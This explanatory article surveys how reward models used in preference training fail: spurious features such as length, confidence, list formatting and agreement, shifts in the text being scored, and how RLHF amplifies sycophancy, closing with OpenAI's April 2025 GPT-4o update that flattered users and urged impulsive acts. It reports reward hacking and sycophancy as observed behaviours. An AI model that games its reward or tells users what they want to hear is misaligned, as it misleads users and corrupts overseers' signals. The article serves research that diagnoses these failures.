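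| | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Confidence the policy states in its answers | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well stated confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the penalty a success. The same training without the penalty didn't change confidence or trivia accuracy, so the penalty caused the damage.

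Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When the policy can no longer gain by writing more, training pushes it towards another feature that the reward model favors. This fits the results on hedging. For a policy that has to be brief, dropping a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" saves words and raises the score. But the experiment doesn't show that confidence caused the drop in accuracy. Shorter answers may also have left out recall or reasoning that the policy needed to get the trivia right, which would explain part of the drop.

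Other features may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter, so a length penalty could favor them. But in the training experiment, the penalty produced no significant change in sycophancy.

### Six possible outcomes of a repair

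Lamparth and colleagues classify a repair by comparing two policies, one trained on the original reward and one on the repaired reward. They check whether the true reward went up or down, and whether any spurious feature other than the targeted one shifted.

| True reward | Other spurious features stay the same | Another spurious feature shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Contaminated success |
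| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty belongs in the bottom right cell. A repair can also move to a different cell when a developer estimates it from different data, such as answers rated by a language model instead of by people.

The definition counts any shift in another feature, in either direction. A length repair that also made a policy less overconfident would count as a contaminated success at best in the table, although most developers would welcome the change.

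### Why a fixed test set can't tell these outcomes apart

Most developers check a repair on an audit distribution. They might measure how often the reward model picks the better answer, or whether its scores still correlate with length. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such test can always distinguish successful removal from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true reward of every answer in the test set.

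Their proof uses three features, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. Only quality matters, but the learned reward adds up all three:

true reward = quality

learned reward = length + confidence + quality

repaired reward = confidence + quality

Each feature is measured on a scale where the starting policy averages zero, with a standard deviation of one. The features follow a normal distribution, and for such a policy KL-penalized training has a simple result. It raises the average of each feature by

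(sum over all features of their correlation with this feature × their weight in the reward) / β

Suppose the starting policy's shorter answers tend to be more confident, so that length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5. With β = 1 and the original reward, average confidence rises by 1 because the reward favors confidence directly and falls by 0.5 because it also favors length, for a net rise of 0.5. With the repaired reward, which no longer favors length, the net rise is 1. Quality changes in the same way if it correlates with length. The table applies the formula to four starting policies in which confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

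| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Average confidence, before and after the repair | Average quality, before and after the repair | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | Successful removal |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 0.5 and 1 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 and 1 | 1.25 and 1 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 1.5 and 1 | Overcorrection |

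(The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 between length and confidence where the table has −0.5. Confidence then falls after the repair, which the definition also counts as substitution.)

All four cases have the same test set, learned reward, repair and true reward, so any accuracy, correlation or reward distance calculated on that test set is also the same. Yet the repair doubles average quality in one case and cuts it by a third in another. The cases differ in which features occur together in the starting policy's answers, and the test set contains no information about that.

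The proof shows that a test can be misleading, not that it usually is. It also assumes that the test answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and the developer knows β, the developer can weight each answer by exp(score/β) to reflect how much more often the trained policy would write it. The weighted averages then estimate what training will do. But they become unreliable when the trained policy favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes, because the sample contains few or none of them.

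The more dependable test is to train a policy on each reward, or use each for best-of-n, and examine the resulting answers, which form the policy-induced distribution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that this is enough to identify the outcome. The result follows almost directly from the definitions of the outcomes, which consist of changes in true reward and in the other features. In practice, someone has to measure the true reward, and the test covers only the features on the list. A policy could pass for length, confidence and sycophancy but have moved to a feature that nobody thought to measure. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least those three features, with two or more starting policies from different model families, and reporting how much the repair changed the size of the scores, because rescaling the scores has the same effect as changing β.

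### What published repairs have shown

Lamparth and colleagues applied this standard to 30 published repairs for preference learning. For five of them, the true reward fell in at least one setting. One of the five is the removal of directions by Fein and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the survey. For 12 others, the papers reported better answers from the trained policy but didn't report on the other spurious features. For the remaining 13, the papers didn't measure whether the policy's answers improved. No paper reported enough to establish a successful removal, or measured the policy's confidence. Many of these repairs may still work, because missing evidence doesn't show that they failed.

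Correcting a reward model for length bias can improve a summary statistic while making the model worse at choosing answers. The method from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2025) estimates how scores change with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. Fein and colleagues applied it to their five reward models. On a set of everyday requests, the average absolute correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when they pooled all prompts, but rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12, among answers to the same prompt. The second figure is the relevant one for best-of-n, which compares only answers to the same prompt. On math problems, the method lowered the best-of-64 accuracy of the Allen Institute's model from 71.5% to 67.9%.

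The researchers' own method did better on the same-prompt correlation, reducing it to 0.04. But with the Allen Institute's model, answers selected after the repair won only 46% of comparisons against those selected before it, even with an adjustment for length.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Because a generative judge explains its verdict, researchers can also check whether it cites quality or surface features. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared judges' reasons with human experts' written explanations of their choices on the same preference pairs. A language model split each expert explanation into separate, concrete points. The judge then listed its five most important reasons, and another model matched them to the experts' points, using each reason at most once. The judge's score, called rationale consistency, is the average share of the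 experts' points that its reasons matched.

In one example, a user wanted advertisements for an app called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. The experts preferred answer B because A left out the name, used hashtags and exceeded the limit, though they also noted that B had dropped the idea of playing in advance. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose B. The larger model, o3, found three of the experts' four points, including the broken limit, but o3-mini found none. It praised B for its emoji and its heading, "Under 100 Characters", without checking the text's length. It might well have chosen B even if B had broken the limit under the same heading.

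The best of 19 language models found only about 40% of the experts' points. The verdicts from o3-mini were about as accurate as those from o3, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. Wang and colleagues use "deceptive alignment" to mean that a correct verdict rests on incorrect reasons, although the term usually means that a model behaves well during training in order to pursue other goals later.

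*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that bad reasoning rarely leads to the right answer in mathematics, but does so more often when a model judges which of two answers is better. There are only two possible verdicts, so a judge that looks only at emoji will still be right about half the time, and more often if better answers happen to contain more of them.

Training on verdicts alone can make the reasons worse. Wang and colleagues trained one judge with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and its rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21%. The share of its reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. They trained a second judge with the reward

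(1 if the verdict is correct, otherwise 0) × quality of the reasons

where the quality is higher if more of the reasons match the experts' points and if the matching ones come early in the list. Suppose the experts made four points. A judge whose first and third reasons match gets (1/1 + 2/3)/4 = 0.42 for a correct verdict. If the third and fifth match instead, it gets (1/3 + 2/5)/4 = 0.18. The multiplication is necessary, because a judge rewarded only for its reasons learned to give verdicts that contradicted them.

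With the combined reward, rationale consistency rose to 37%. The judge's verdicts also improved on tests that ignore its reasons, which suggests that it had learned more than how to write what experts write. Its accuracy was 87.1% instead of 84.9% on RM-Bench, which includes pairs designed to expose style biases, and 82.0% instead of 75.7% on JudgeBench, which tests knowledge and reasoning. A policy trained with this judge scored 69% on creative writing, compared with 62% for a policy trained with the judge that lacked the combined reward.

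Rationale consistency still doesn't prove which features a judge relies on. Wang and colleagues point out that a judge's written explanation may justify a verdict it reached in some other way. A judge can also lose points for giving a valid reason that the experts didn't mention. Changing a single feature and checking whether the verdict changes, as in the tests of length and hedging, gives more direct evidence of what influences the judge.

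### When people want longer or more cautious answers

Length was the most common cause of disagreement in the preference data that Zhang and colleagues studied, which suggests that many people care about it. Fein and colleagues ask only that extra words not lead a reward model to prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. That standard works for mathematics, but it doesn't determine how long a reply about necklaces should be.

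The formal definition can also give a misleading result when people disagree. Suppose half of all users value a long reply at 1 and a short one at 0, and the other half do the reverse. If the true reward is the average, both replies get 0.5, and length counts as spurious even though every user cares about it. The answer also depends on whose preferences are in the data. Lamparth and colleagues cite a comparison of two preference datasets in which the rule "prefer neutrality over information" matched 58% of the relevant labels in one and 41% in the other. A developer who relied on the first dataset to treat informativeness as a bias would remove something that most labelers in the second wanted.

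A developer can test whether a repair has removed something useful by applying only a fraction of it. If the full repair lowers the true reward but half of it raises the true reward, the full repair was too strong. If every fraction lowers it, the feature was probably contributing to quality, at least in the answers that this policy writes.

For hedging, the right amount depends on how likely the answer is to be correct. Suppose a direct correct answer is worth 1, a hedged correct one 0.8, a hedged wrong one 0.3 and a direct wrong one 0, which follows the ranking that Fein and colleagues propose. If the policy is right with probability p, a direct answer is worth p on average, and a hedged one is worth

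0.8p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Hedging is better whenever the policy's answer has less than a 60% chance of being correct. A reward model that always penalizes hedging trains the policy to guess confidently on questions it gets right 30% of the time. If the reward model always rewards hedging, the policy learns to sound unsure even about settled facts, such as that antibiotics don't cure colds.

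## Does it judge as well on text unlike its training data?

A reward model that has learned to favor long answers stays accurate while longer answers tend to be better. If they are better in 70% of the training pairs but only 40% of the pairs it scores later, the same preference lowers its accuracy on the later pairs, even though the model hasn't changed.

### Three ways the text can change

The prompts may differ from those in the training data. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of CNN and Daily Mail news articles. The same labelers had judged both kinds of summary.

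The answers can also come from a different model while the prompts stay the same. Lin and colleagues also tested this shift, keeping the prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs, and having Llama 3 8B write new answers, which GPT-4 then compared. Developers face this shift whenever they use a reward model trained on answers from someone else's language model.

Reinforcement learning causes a third kind of shift, because the policy keeps changing during training. Training moves the policy toward answers with high scores, and some of these score high only because the reward model is wrong about them. The new answers are therefore not a random sample of unfamiliar text.

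More labels on the starting policy's answers may not help. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) explains this as a shift in the inputs combined with a reward model that can't reproduce people's judgements exactly. Suppose answers get better up to 200 words and worse after that, but the reward model can only learn a straight line. If the starting policy writes 50 to 150 words, the best line slopes upward, however many labels there are. Once the policy writes 300 words, the best line slopes downward, but the reward model still uses the old one. A more flexible reward model could represent the whole curve, but it couldn't learn where the curve turns from answers of up to 150 words.

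### Translated summaries

LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured the first two kinds of shift separately in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*. To test a reward model built on DeBERTa, they took English summaries like those in its training data and translated the posts, the summaries or both into French, Spanish and German. The table gives averages over the three languages, with expected calibration error (ECE) as the measure of miscalibration.

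| Translated part | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Answers | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the answers cost about three times as much accuracy as translating the prompts. It also made the calibration worse. If the reward model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 87% on the original pairs and 86% on those with translated answers, so it barely registered the change. Some of the lost accuracy may come from the machine translation, which could have spoiled a summary that was originally the better one. (The survey by Liu and colleagues attributes the 65.7% to random word changes, but it comes from the translated answers.)

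In a separate experiment, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced more and more words. When they changed a moderate share of the words in the answers, accuracy fell faster than confidence. When they changed most of them, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original text. This improvement doesn't show good judgment, because a reward model that predicts 50% for two pieces of gibberish and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated. Even completely random prompts lowered accuracy less than the researchers expected. The reward model must therefore have judged many summaries without much regard to the post, even though checking a summary's accuracy requires reading the post.

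The researchers also tried to detect unfamiliar text from the scores alone, using

−log(e^r(A) + e^r(B))

which is high when both answers have low scores. This separated pairs with translated answers from the originals with an AUROC of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. For translated prompts, it was 0.63. One weakness is that each prompt's zero point is arbitrary, so two low scores may mean nothing.

### Twenty-five reward models with the same accuracy

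Even reward models trained on the same preference pairs can respond differently to text unlike their training data. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) trained five copies of the language model T5 from scratch. The copies differed only in their random seed, which set the initial parameters and the sample of internet text used for pretraining. They then fine-tuned each copy five times per task with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size.

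On text like their training data, the 25 reward models were almost equally accurate. At the largest size, average accuracy was 71.4% for summaries and 69.2% for helpful dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 percentage points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds scored the same 16 answers, they gave the top score to different answers more than half the time.

Each reward model also scored the answers it chose higher than the other models did. Models with the same pretraining seed scored them somewhat lower, and models with a different seed scored them much lower. The disagreement grew when a policy was trained against one reward model with reinforcement learning. As training went on, the rank correlation between different models' scores for the policy's answers fell, and it was lowest between models with different pretraining seeds.

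This is called underspecification. The training data and the usual accuracy test do not determine how the model will behave on other data. In the answer-length example, many curves fit the answers of up to 150 words equally well but differ at 300. The seed helps determine which one a reward model learns. A developer who trains only one reward model and measures its accuracy on familiar data cannot see this.

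### Why averaging helps, and which errors survive

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of them. Suppose five models each score a bad answer, and one of them mistakenly gives it 5 points too many. The average is then only 1 point too high. More generally, if each model's error has variance v and any two errors have correlation ρ, the error of an average over k models has variance

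v × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k)

If each model's error has variance v, the average of five models with unrelated errors has an error variance of 0.2v. With a correlation of 0.6 between errors, it is 0.68v, and even a thousand models wouldn't bring it below 0.6v. An ensemble therefore needs models that make different errors, which is why it matters whether they were pretrained with different seeds.

Eisenstein and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the best of several summaries: a single reward model, an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and an ensemble that varied the pretraining seed. They used a larger reward model, trained on the same data, to compare each chosen summary with one from the starting policy. It scored the chosen summary higher 85.3% of the time for the single model, 87.3% for the fine-tuning ensemble, and 90% for the pretraining ensemble. The larger model might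 share errors with the models it evaluated, but a separately trained language model also preferred the ensembles' choices.

All five members of the ensemble shared some errors. In reinforcement learning for helpful dialogue, the share of answers formatted as lists rose to about half when policies were trained against the ensemble or against any of three of its members. In the preference data, lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers. Summaries doubled in length, though policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter ones with fewer numbers, which leaves less to get wrong but also tells the reader less.

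Penalizing disagreement doesn't prevent this. One of the tested methods subtracts the standard deviation of the five scores from their average. If all five models score a bad answer 5 points too high, the standard deviation is zero and the answer keeps its 5 extra points. The researchers suggest that disagreement within an ensemble measures uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers in the training data, but that far from this boundary the models can all extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

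### The implicit reward of direct preference optimization

Lin and colleagues asked whether the implicit reward of a policy trained with direct preference optimization judges text unlike its training data as well as a separate, explicit reward model does. They started from three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, trained both kinds of reward model on one of three preference datasets, and tested them on that dataset and five others.

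On familiar data, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward in 52% of the experiments, so the two were about equal. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward was less accurate by 3% on average and by 7% at most. It also did worse when only the prompts changed (from Reddit to news) and when only the answers changed (to those from Llama 3).

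The difference also affected training. Starting from the same policy, the researchers ran two further rounds of direct preference optimization on new prompts, using either the explicit or the implicit reward to label the policy's new answers. The policy's win rate against GPT-4 rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit reward and to 11.1% with the implicit one.

### Large shifts that did little harm

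The apparent difference between two kinds of text is a poor guide to how well a reward model trained on one will judge the other. In *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) built 69 shifts between training and test data, some extreme and others designed to expose a particular mistake. A 30-billion-parameter reward model trained to judge answers to Python programming tasks was 84% accurate on US history questions. Only the tests designed to expose mistakes gave reason to doubt that the model had learned to recognize when an answer follows an instruction.

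In one of those tests, the prompt asks for an animal that barks and forbids capital letters, but mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. Reward models trained on ordinary instructions often scored answers in capitals higher. They also gave higher scores to accurate answers when the instruction asked for an inaccurate one, and to answers that repeated common misconceptions.

Many of these mistakes favored text with low perplexity, which is text that a language model is likely to write. Clymer and colleagues compared the reward model's choices with the rule "choose the more probable answer". Across all the tests, the reward model was right 66% of the time but agreed with the rule 70% of the time, so it was better at picking the more probable answer than the one that followed the instruction. This may also explain its success on extreme shifts, where the correct answer was often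 the more probable one.

It is less clear why reward models behave this way. If they had learned probability as a spurious feature, they should have relied on it more when it had worked better in their training data, but the correlation between the two was only 0.2. The researchers suggest that features common in pretraining text, such as an agreeable tone, may be easier for reward models to learn, but they call the evidence for this weak. Larger models did better on the extreme shifts, but on average they did no better on the tests designed to expose mistakes.

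### Newer reward models

The results so far come from 2023 and 2024 and from models that are weak by today's standards, but later work has found the same kind of fragility in stronger ones. *reWordBench* (2025), from Meta, changed the inputs of leading reward models in ways that preserve the meaning or at least the correct ranking. Accuracy fell substantially, in some cases to well below chance. Random guessing would score 50%, so in those cases the reward models must have relied on features that favored the worse response after the changes. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved the drop in accuracy on one difficult set of chat questions, and it also helped with other kinds of changes.

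*Chasing the Tail* (2025) shows that better answers don't necessarily make better training data. In its experiment, one reward model learned from pairs of answers written by the policy itself, Qwen3-8B-Base, and another from pairs written by the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 labeled both sets and also judged the final policies, so the target was the same throughout. The policy trained with the first reward model had a win rate of 26.8%, compared with 22.4% for the second. Combining the two sets raised the win rate to 30.7%, but the score on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, stayed at about 0.30. The paper suggests that the stronger model's answers may have mainly taught the reward model surface features that GPT-4.1 favors.

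### Updating the reward model during training

If the policy keeps changing, the most direct remedy is to keep training the reward model on new labels for the policy's current answers. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) alternates between updating the reward model on new choices and updating the policy, with a simulator making the choices instead of people. This worked better than training on a fixed set of labels. Using the new choices to update the policy directly, without a reward model, brought only part of the improvement.

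Human labels are expensive, so Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones. They retrain the reward model at intervals and give each old pair of answers, A and B, the weight

π(A) × π(B) / (π₀(A) × π₀(B))

where π is the current policy and π₀ the starting one. Pairs that the current policy is likely to write then count for more. On summarization with a 1-billion-parameter policy, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by the larger reward model that had supplied the labels.

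Most of the gain may come from the method's change to the KL penalty rather than from the weights. The penalty measures distance from the most recent policy instead of the starting one. In a separate comparison with one run each, ordinary training reached 59.6%, the new penalty alone 67.5%, and the full method 71.7%. The researchers also had to raise the weights to the power of 0.001 to keep a few pairs from dominating. As a result, a pair that had become a million times less likely still counted about 99% as much as one whose probability hadn't changed.

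### Using the policy's internal states

Huang and colleagues propose giving the reward model more information about the policy it scores. Their method, R2M, combines the policy's hidden states (its internal activations) for each answer with the reward model's own representation of the text. After each policy update, R2M pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring of several answers to a prompt as a new preference example, without new human labels. It trains only an added layer and the final scoring layer on these pairs, with an extra loss term that spreads the scores apart.

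The paper defines the misalignment error as

ε = average over the current policy's answers of |r(x, y) − r*(x, y)|

where r* is the true human reward. This definition also counts harmless differences, such as a constant added to every score. The paper then derives two upper bounds:

ordinary reward model: ε ≤ C + L × Δ

with hidden states: ε ≤ √(1 − γ) × C + L × Δ

Δ measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far the policy's answers have moved from the starting policy's. L is the upper limit on how fast the score can change with the text, and C is the upper limit on the error from missing or misleading hidden states. γ is the average similarity between the combined state and an ideal one that would match the truly preferred answer.

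The second bound is lower whenever γ is above zero, but no one can check whether it is, because no one can observe the ideal state. The proof also assumes that with the ideal state, the error is at most L × Δ. At the start of training, Δ is zero, so the score would have to be exactly right. The proof therefore assumes that there are no wrong labels or spurious features. A smaller upper bound also doesn't guarantee a smaller error, just as a suitcase that weighs at most 20 kilograms may still be heavier than one that weighs at most 30.

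The shift term, L × Δ, is the same in both bounds. The paper concludes that hidden states help more as the shift grows, but for a fixed γ the formulas imply the opposite. With C = L = 1 and γ = 0.75, the hidden states lower the bound by 45% when Δ is 0.1 (from 1.1 to 0.6), but by only 26% when Δ is 0.9 (from 1.9 to 1.4).

The experiments are better evidence than the bound. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) later tested R2M as a rival to its own method. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark where a language model compares answers. All the policies were trained with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The two studies used different opponents and judges, so figures are comparable only within a row.

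| Study | Policy | GRPO alone | GRPO with R2M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 22.7% | 25.8% |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 29.5% | 35.6% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B | 16.3% | 17.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 51.7% | 52.0% |

Without the length adjustment, R2M lowered Qwen2.5-3B's win rate in the second study from 24.4% to 21.1% and raised Qwen3-4B's from 59.8% to 62.3%. The gains are therefore much less certain than they appeared in the first study.

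Huang and colleagues showed in their experiments that the hidden states contribute something. Updating only the scoring layer, without hidden states, gave win rates of 23.5% and 32.0% for the two policies, less than full R2M. Adding hidden states without training the new layer lowered Qwen2.5-3B's win rate to 17.4%. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with the other. But this accuracy was measured on fixed test pairs, so the gain doesn't show that the reward model had become better at judging the trained policy's own answers.

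A reward model that learns from its own scores can also reinforce its mistakes. If it gives the confident wrong answer about antibiotics the highest score, the update raises that score further. Wang and colleagues found that training on only the highest- and lowest-scoring answers left average accuracy on six benchmarks at about 76%. Their method, SAVE, estimates the average score for each prompt, ignores answers that score close to it, and pushes the other scores further from it. With the better of two policies, SAVE raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 77.3%. More training on old preference data gave 76.4%, and SAVE with a frozen policy gave 76.5%, so answers from a changing policy seem to help a little.

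### Is it the shift or the target?

Suppose a reward model prefers confident wrong answers to medical questions from a new policy. It may never have learned to judge such answers, or it may have learned to prefer them from labelers who were impressed by confidence. To find out which, a developer can have the original labelers and medical experts judge the same answers, some from the original data and some from the new policy.

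| The reward model agrees with | If the fault is distribution shift | If the fault is a wrong target |
|---|---|---|
| the original labelers on familiar answers | Yes | Yes |
| experts on familiar answers | Yes | No |
| the original labelers on new answers | No | Yes |

New labels also affect the two faults differently. If the shift is the cause, training on correct labels for the new answers fixes the errors, and the original labelers could supply those labels. If the target is wrong, training on more labels from the same people reinforces the mistake. Experts' labels can correct the reward model on the new answers, but the old labels still favor confidence on the familiar ones, and so will any new labels from the original labelers.

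Clymer and colleagues ran a version of this test. For each shift, they fine-tuned the model on up to 650 correctly labeled examples of the new kind. Accuracy then came close to 100% on most shifts, so the model had been able to make the right distinctions but hadn't learned to do so from the original data. The researchers warn that fine-tuning might also teach a new skill or shortcut. In their tests for flattery, for example, certain phrases in the prompt always indicated the correct answer, so they removed those phrases before measuring.

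If training on correct labels doesn't help even on the new answers, the reward model may be too weak to learn the distinction. It will then fit those labels poorly, whereas a reward model with the wrong target can fit its labels almost perfectly.

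## What if the labels themselves reward the wrong thing?

If labelers are impressed by the confident wrong answer about antibiotics, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will reward bad advice. A preference label records only that someone saw two answers and liked one better. Developers use it as a stand-in for other things, such as whether the answer is true, helps the user, or does what the developer intended. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) shows how an answer can win approval without benefiting the user. It studied sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in answers about personal conflicts. People rated the sycophantic answers as better (an effect of +0.38 in the study's regression) and were more inclined to come back for more (+0.51). They also became more convinced that they were in the right (+1.08)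 and less willing to repair the conflict (−0.53).

### Do labelers favor agreement?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether people prefer answers that agree with the user, using three sets of human labels. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, Chatbot Arena collects votes from users of a public website, and Community Alignment has annotators in five countries. A language model graded how far each answer agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows how often people preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

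| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and in all three datasets the two answers were most often equally agreeable. Part of the preference is harmless, since an assistant should agree with a user who is right. But a reward model could learn to reward agreement from cases where the user's claim is valid, and then reward it when the claim is invalid, as it might with any spurious feature. The study didn't train models on these labels, so it doesn't show whether this happens.

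### How a slight preference becomes a strong tendency

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when biased labels make a policy more sycophantic. They count an answer as sycophantic if it agrees with a false belief the user has expressed or implied. Their argument has two steps, and the second, from the reward to the policy, is easier to explain first.

KL-penalized training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score/β), up to a constant for the prompt. Let p be the share of the starting policy's answers that agree with the false belief. Let M₁ be the average of exp(score/β) over the agreeing answers, M₀ the average over the correcting ones, and Z the average over all answers. Then

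change in the share that agree = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Agreement becomes more common exactly when M₁ is larger than M₀. If labelers choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time, it scores 0.41 higher. At β = 0.1, that difference raises the policy's rate of agreeing with the user from 10% to 87%. The factor p × (1 − p) makes the change small if the policy hardly ever agreed before. The same reward raises agreement from 0.1% to only about 5%.

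The first step goes from the labels to the reward. Only comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting answer can create a gap between the two groups. For each such pair, let P be the chance that labelers choose the agreeing answer. Shapira and colleagues define the bias as

average over these pairs of ln(P / (1 − P))

If the Bradley–Terry model describes the labelers correctly, this equals the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting answers. When optimization is weak, the sign of the gap determines whether agreement rises or falls.

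A majority preference for agreement doesn't guarantee a positive average gap. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are mildly supportive and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so fawning that they win only 1% of the time. Labelers then choose agreement 54% of the time, but the average gap is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09. With very weak optimization (β = 20), a policy that started out agreeing half the time agrees slightly less often, 49.9% of the time, but it agrees 57% of the time at β = 1 and 98% at β = 0.1. A small average gap can therefore be misleading, because stronger optimization nearly eliminates the fawning answers and favors the mildly supportive ones.

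The labels are a less reliable guide to the reward when no set of scores can reproduce the labelers' choices. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which the labels favor agreement by the paper's measure, but the fitted scores favor correction. They prove that this can't happen if the bias is large compared with the error of the fit.

Labelers might favor agreement because it feels supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes matter most when people label answers to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena users vote on their own conversations, and the high figure for invalid moral claims there is consistent with this conjecture, but the datasets differ in many other ways.

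### Sixty-four agreeing and 64 correcting answers

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues added a user's opinion to factual questions. In one example, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and tentatively suggests that it can. In other prompts, the user challenges the assistant's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Three public reward models, with 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, then scored all 128.

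The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. Training on the prompts where agreement scored higher would make the policy more sycophantic, even though correction scored higher on most prompts.

A second experiment tested this prediction with best-of-n. On prompts where agreement had scored higher, choosing from more answers made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user. On the remaining prompts, it made agreement less likely. The scores used to divide the prompts came from answers by a different language model, so the result doesn't just repeat the first measurement.

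The 30–40% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect. Instructions to support the user may also produce a warmer or more assertive style, which the researchers didn't control for. One of the prompts they print is a question about the assistant's favorite color, where there is no false belief to correct.

Newer reward models show a similar weakness. Fein and colleagues took questions on which a reward model had ranked the correct answer first and added a wrong answer suggested by the user. The Skywork model built on Llama 8B then scored the user's answer above the correct one 12% of the time on questions with plausible wrong answers, and 51% of the time on multiple-choice math. For the Allen Institute's model, the figures were 27% and 76%.

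None of this proves that biased labels are the cause. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a policy can learn sycophancy from preference data on neutral subjects, depending on which model generated the data.

Shapira and colleagues also derive a repair. On prompts with a false belief, the developer subtracts

λ = β × ln(M₁ / M₀)

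from the score of every agreeing answer, whenever this is positive. In the example with a uniform 60% preference, λ is 0.41, exactly the unwanted margin. Of all policies that agree no more often than the starting policy, the result is the closest to the one that training would otherwise produce. But it leaves the sycophancy of the starting policy in place, and the developer needs a reliable way to detect both agreement and false beliefs. The researchers didn't test the repair in training.

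### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to ChatGPT that made GPT-4o flatter users, encourage their anger and urge them to act impulsively. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift.

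An added signal can do this if it has enough weight. Suppose the primary reward scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 3 points higher. If the primary reward has a weight of 0.9 and the thumbs signal 0.1, the honest answer leads by 0.6 points. If the weights change to 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer leads by 0.2.

Approval also misled OpenAI when it tested the update. The small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but a trial that measures approval can't reveal that training has relied on approval too much. Some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no test for sycophancy, and the company went with the users' response.

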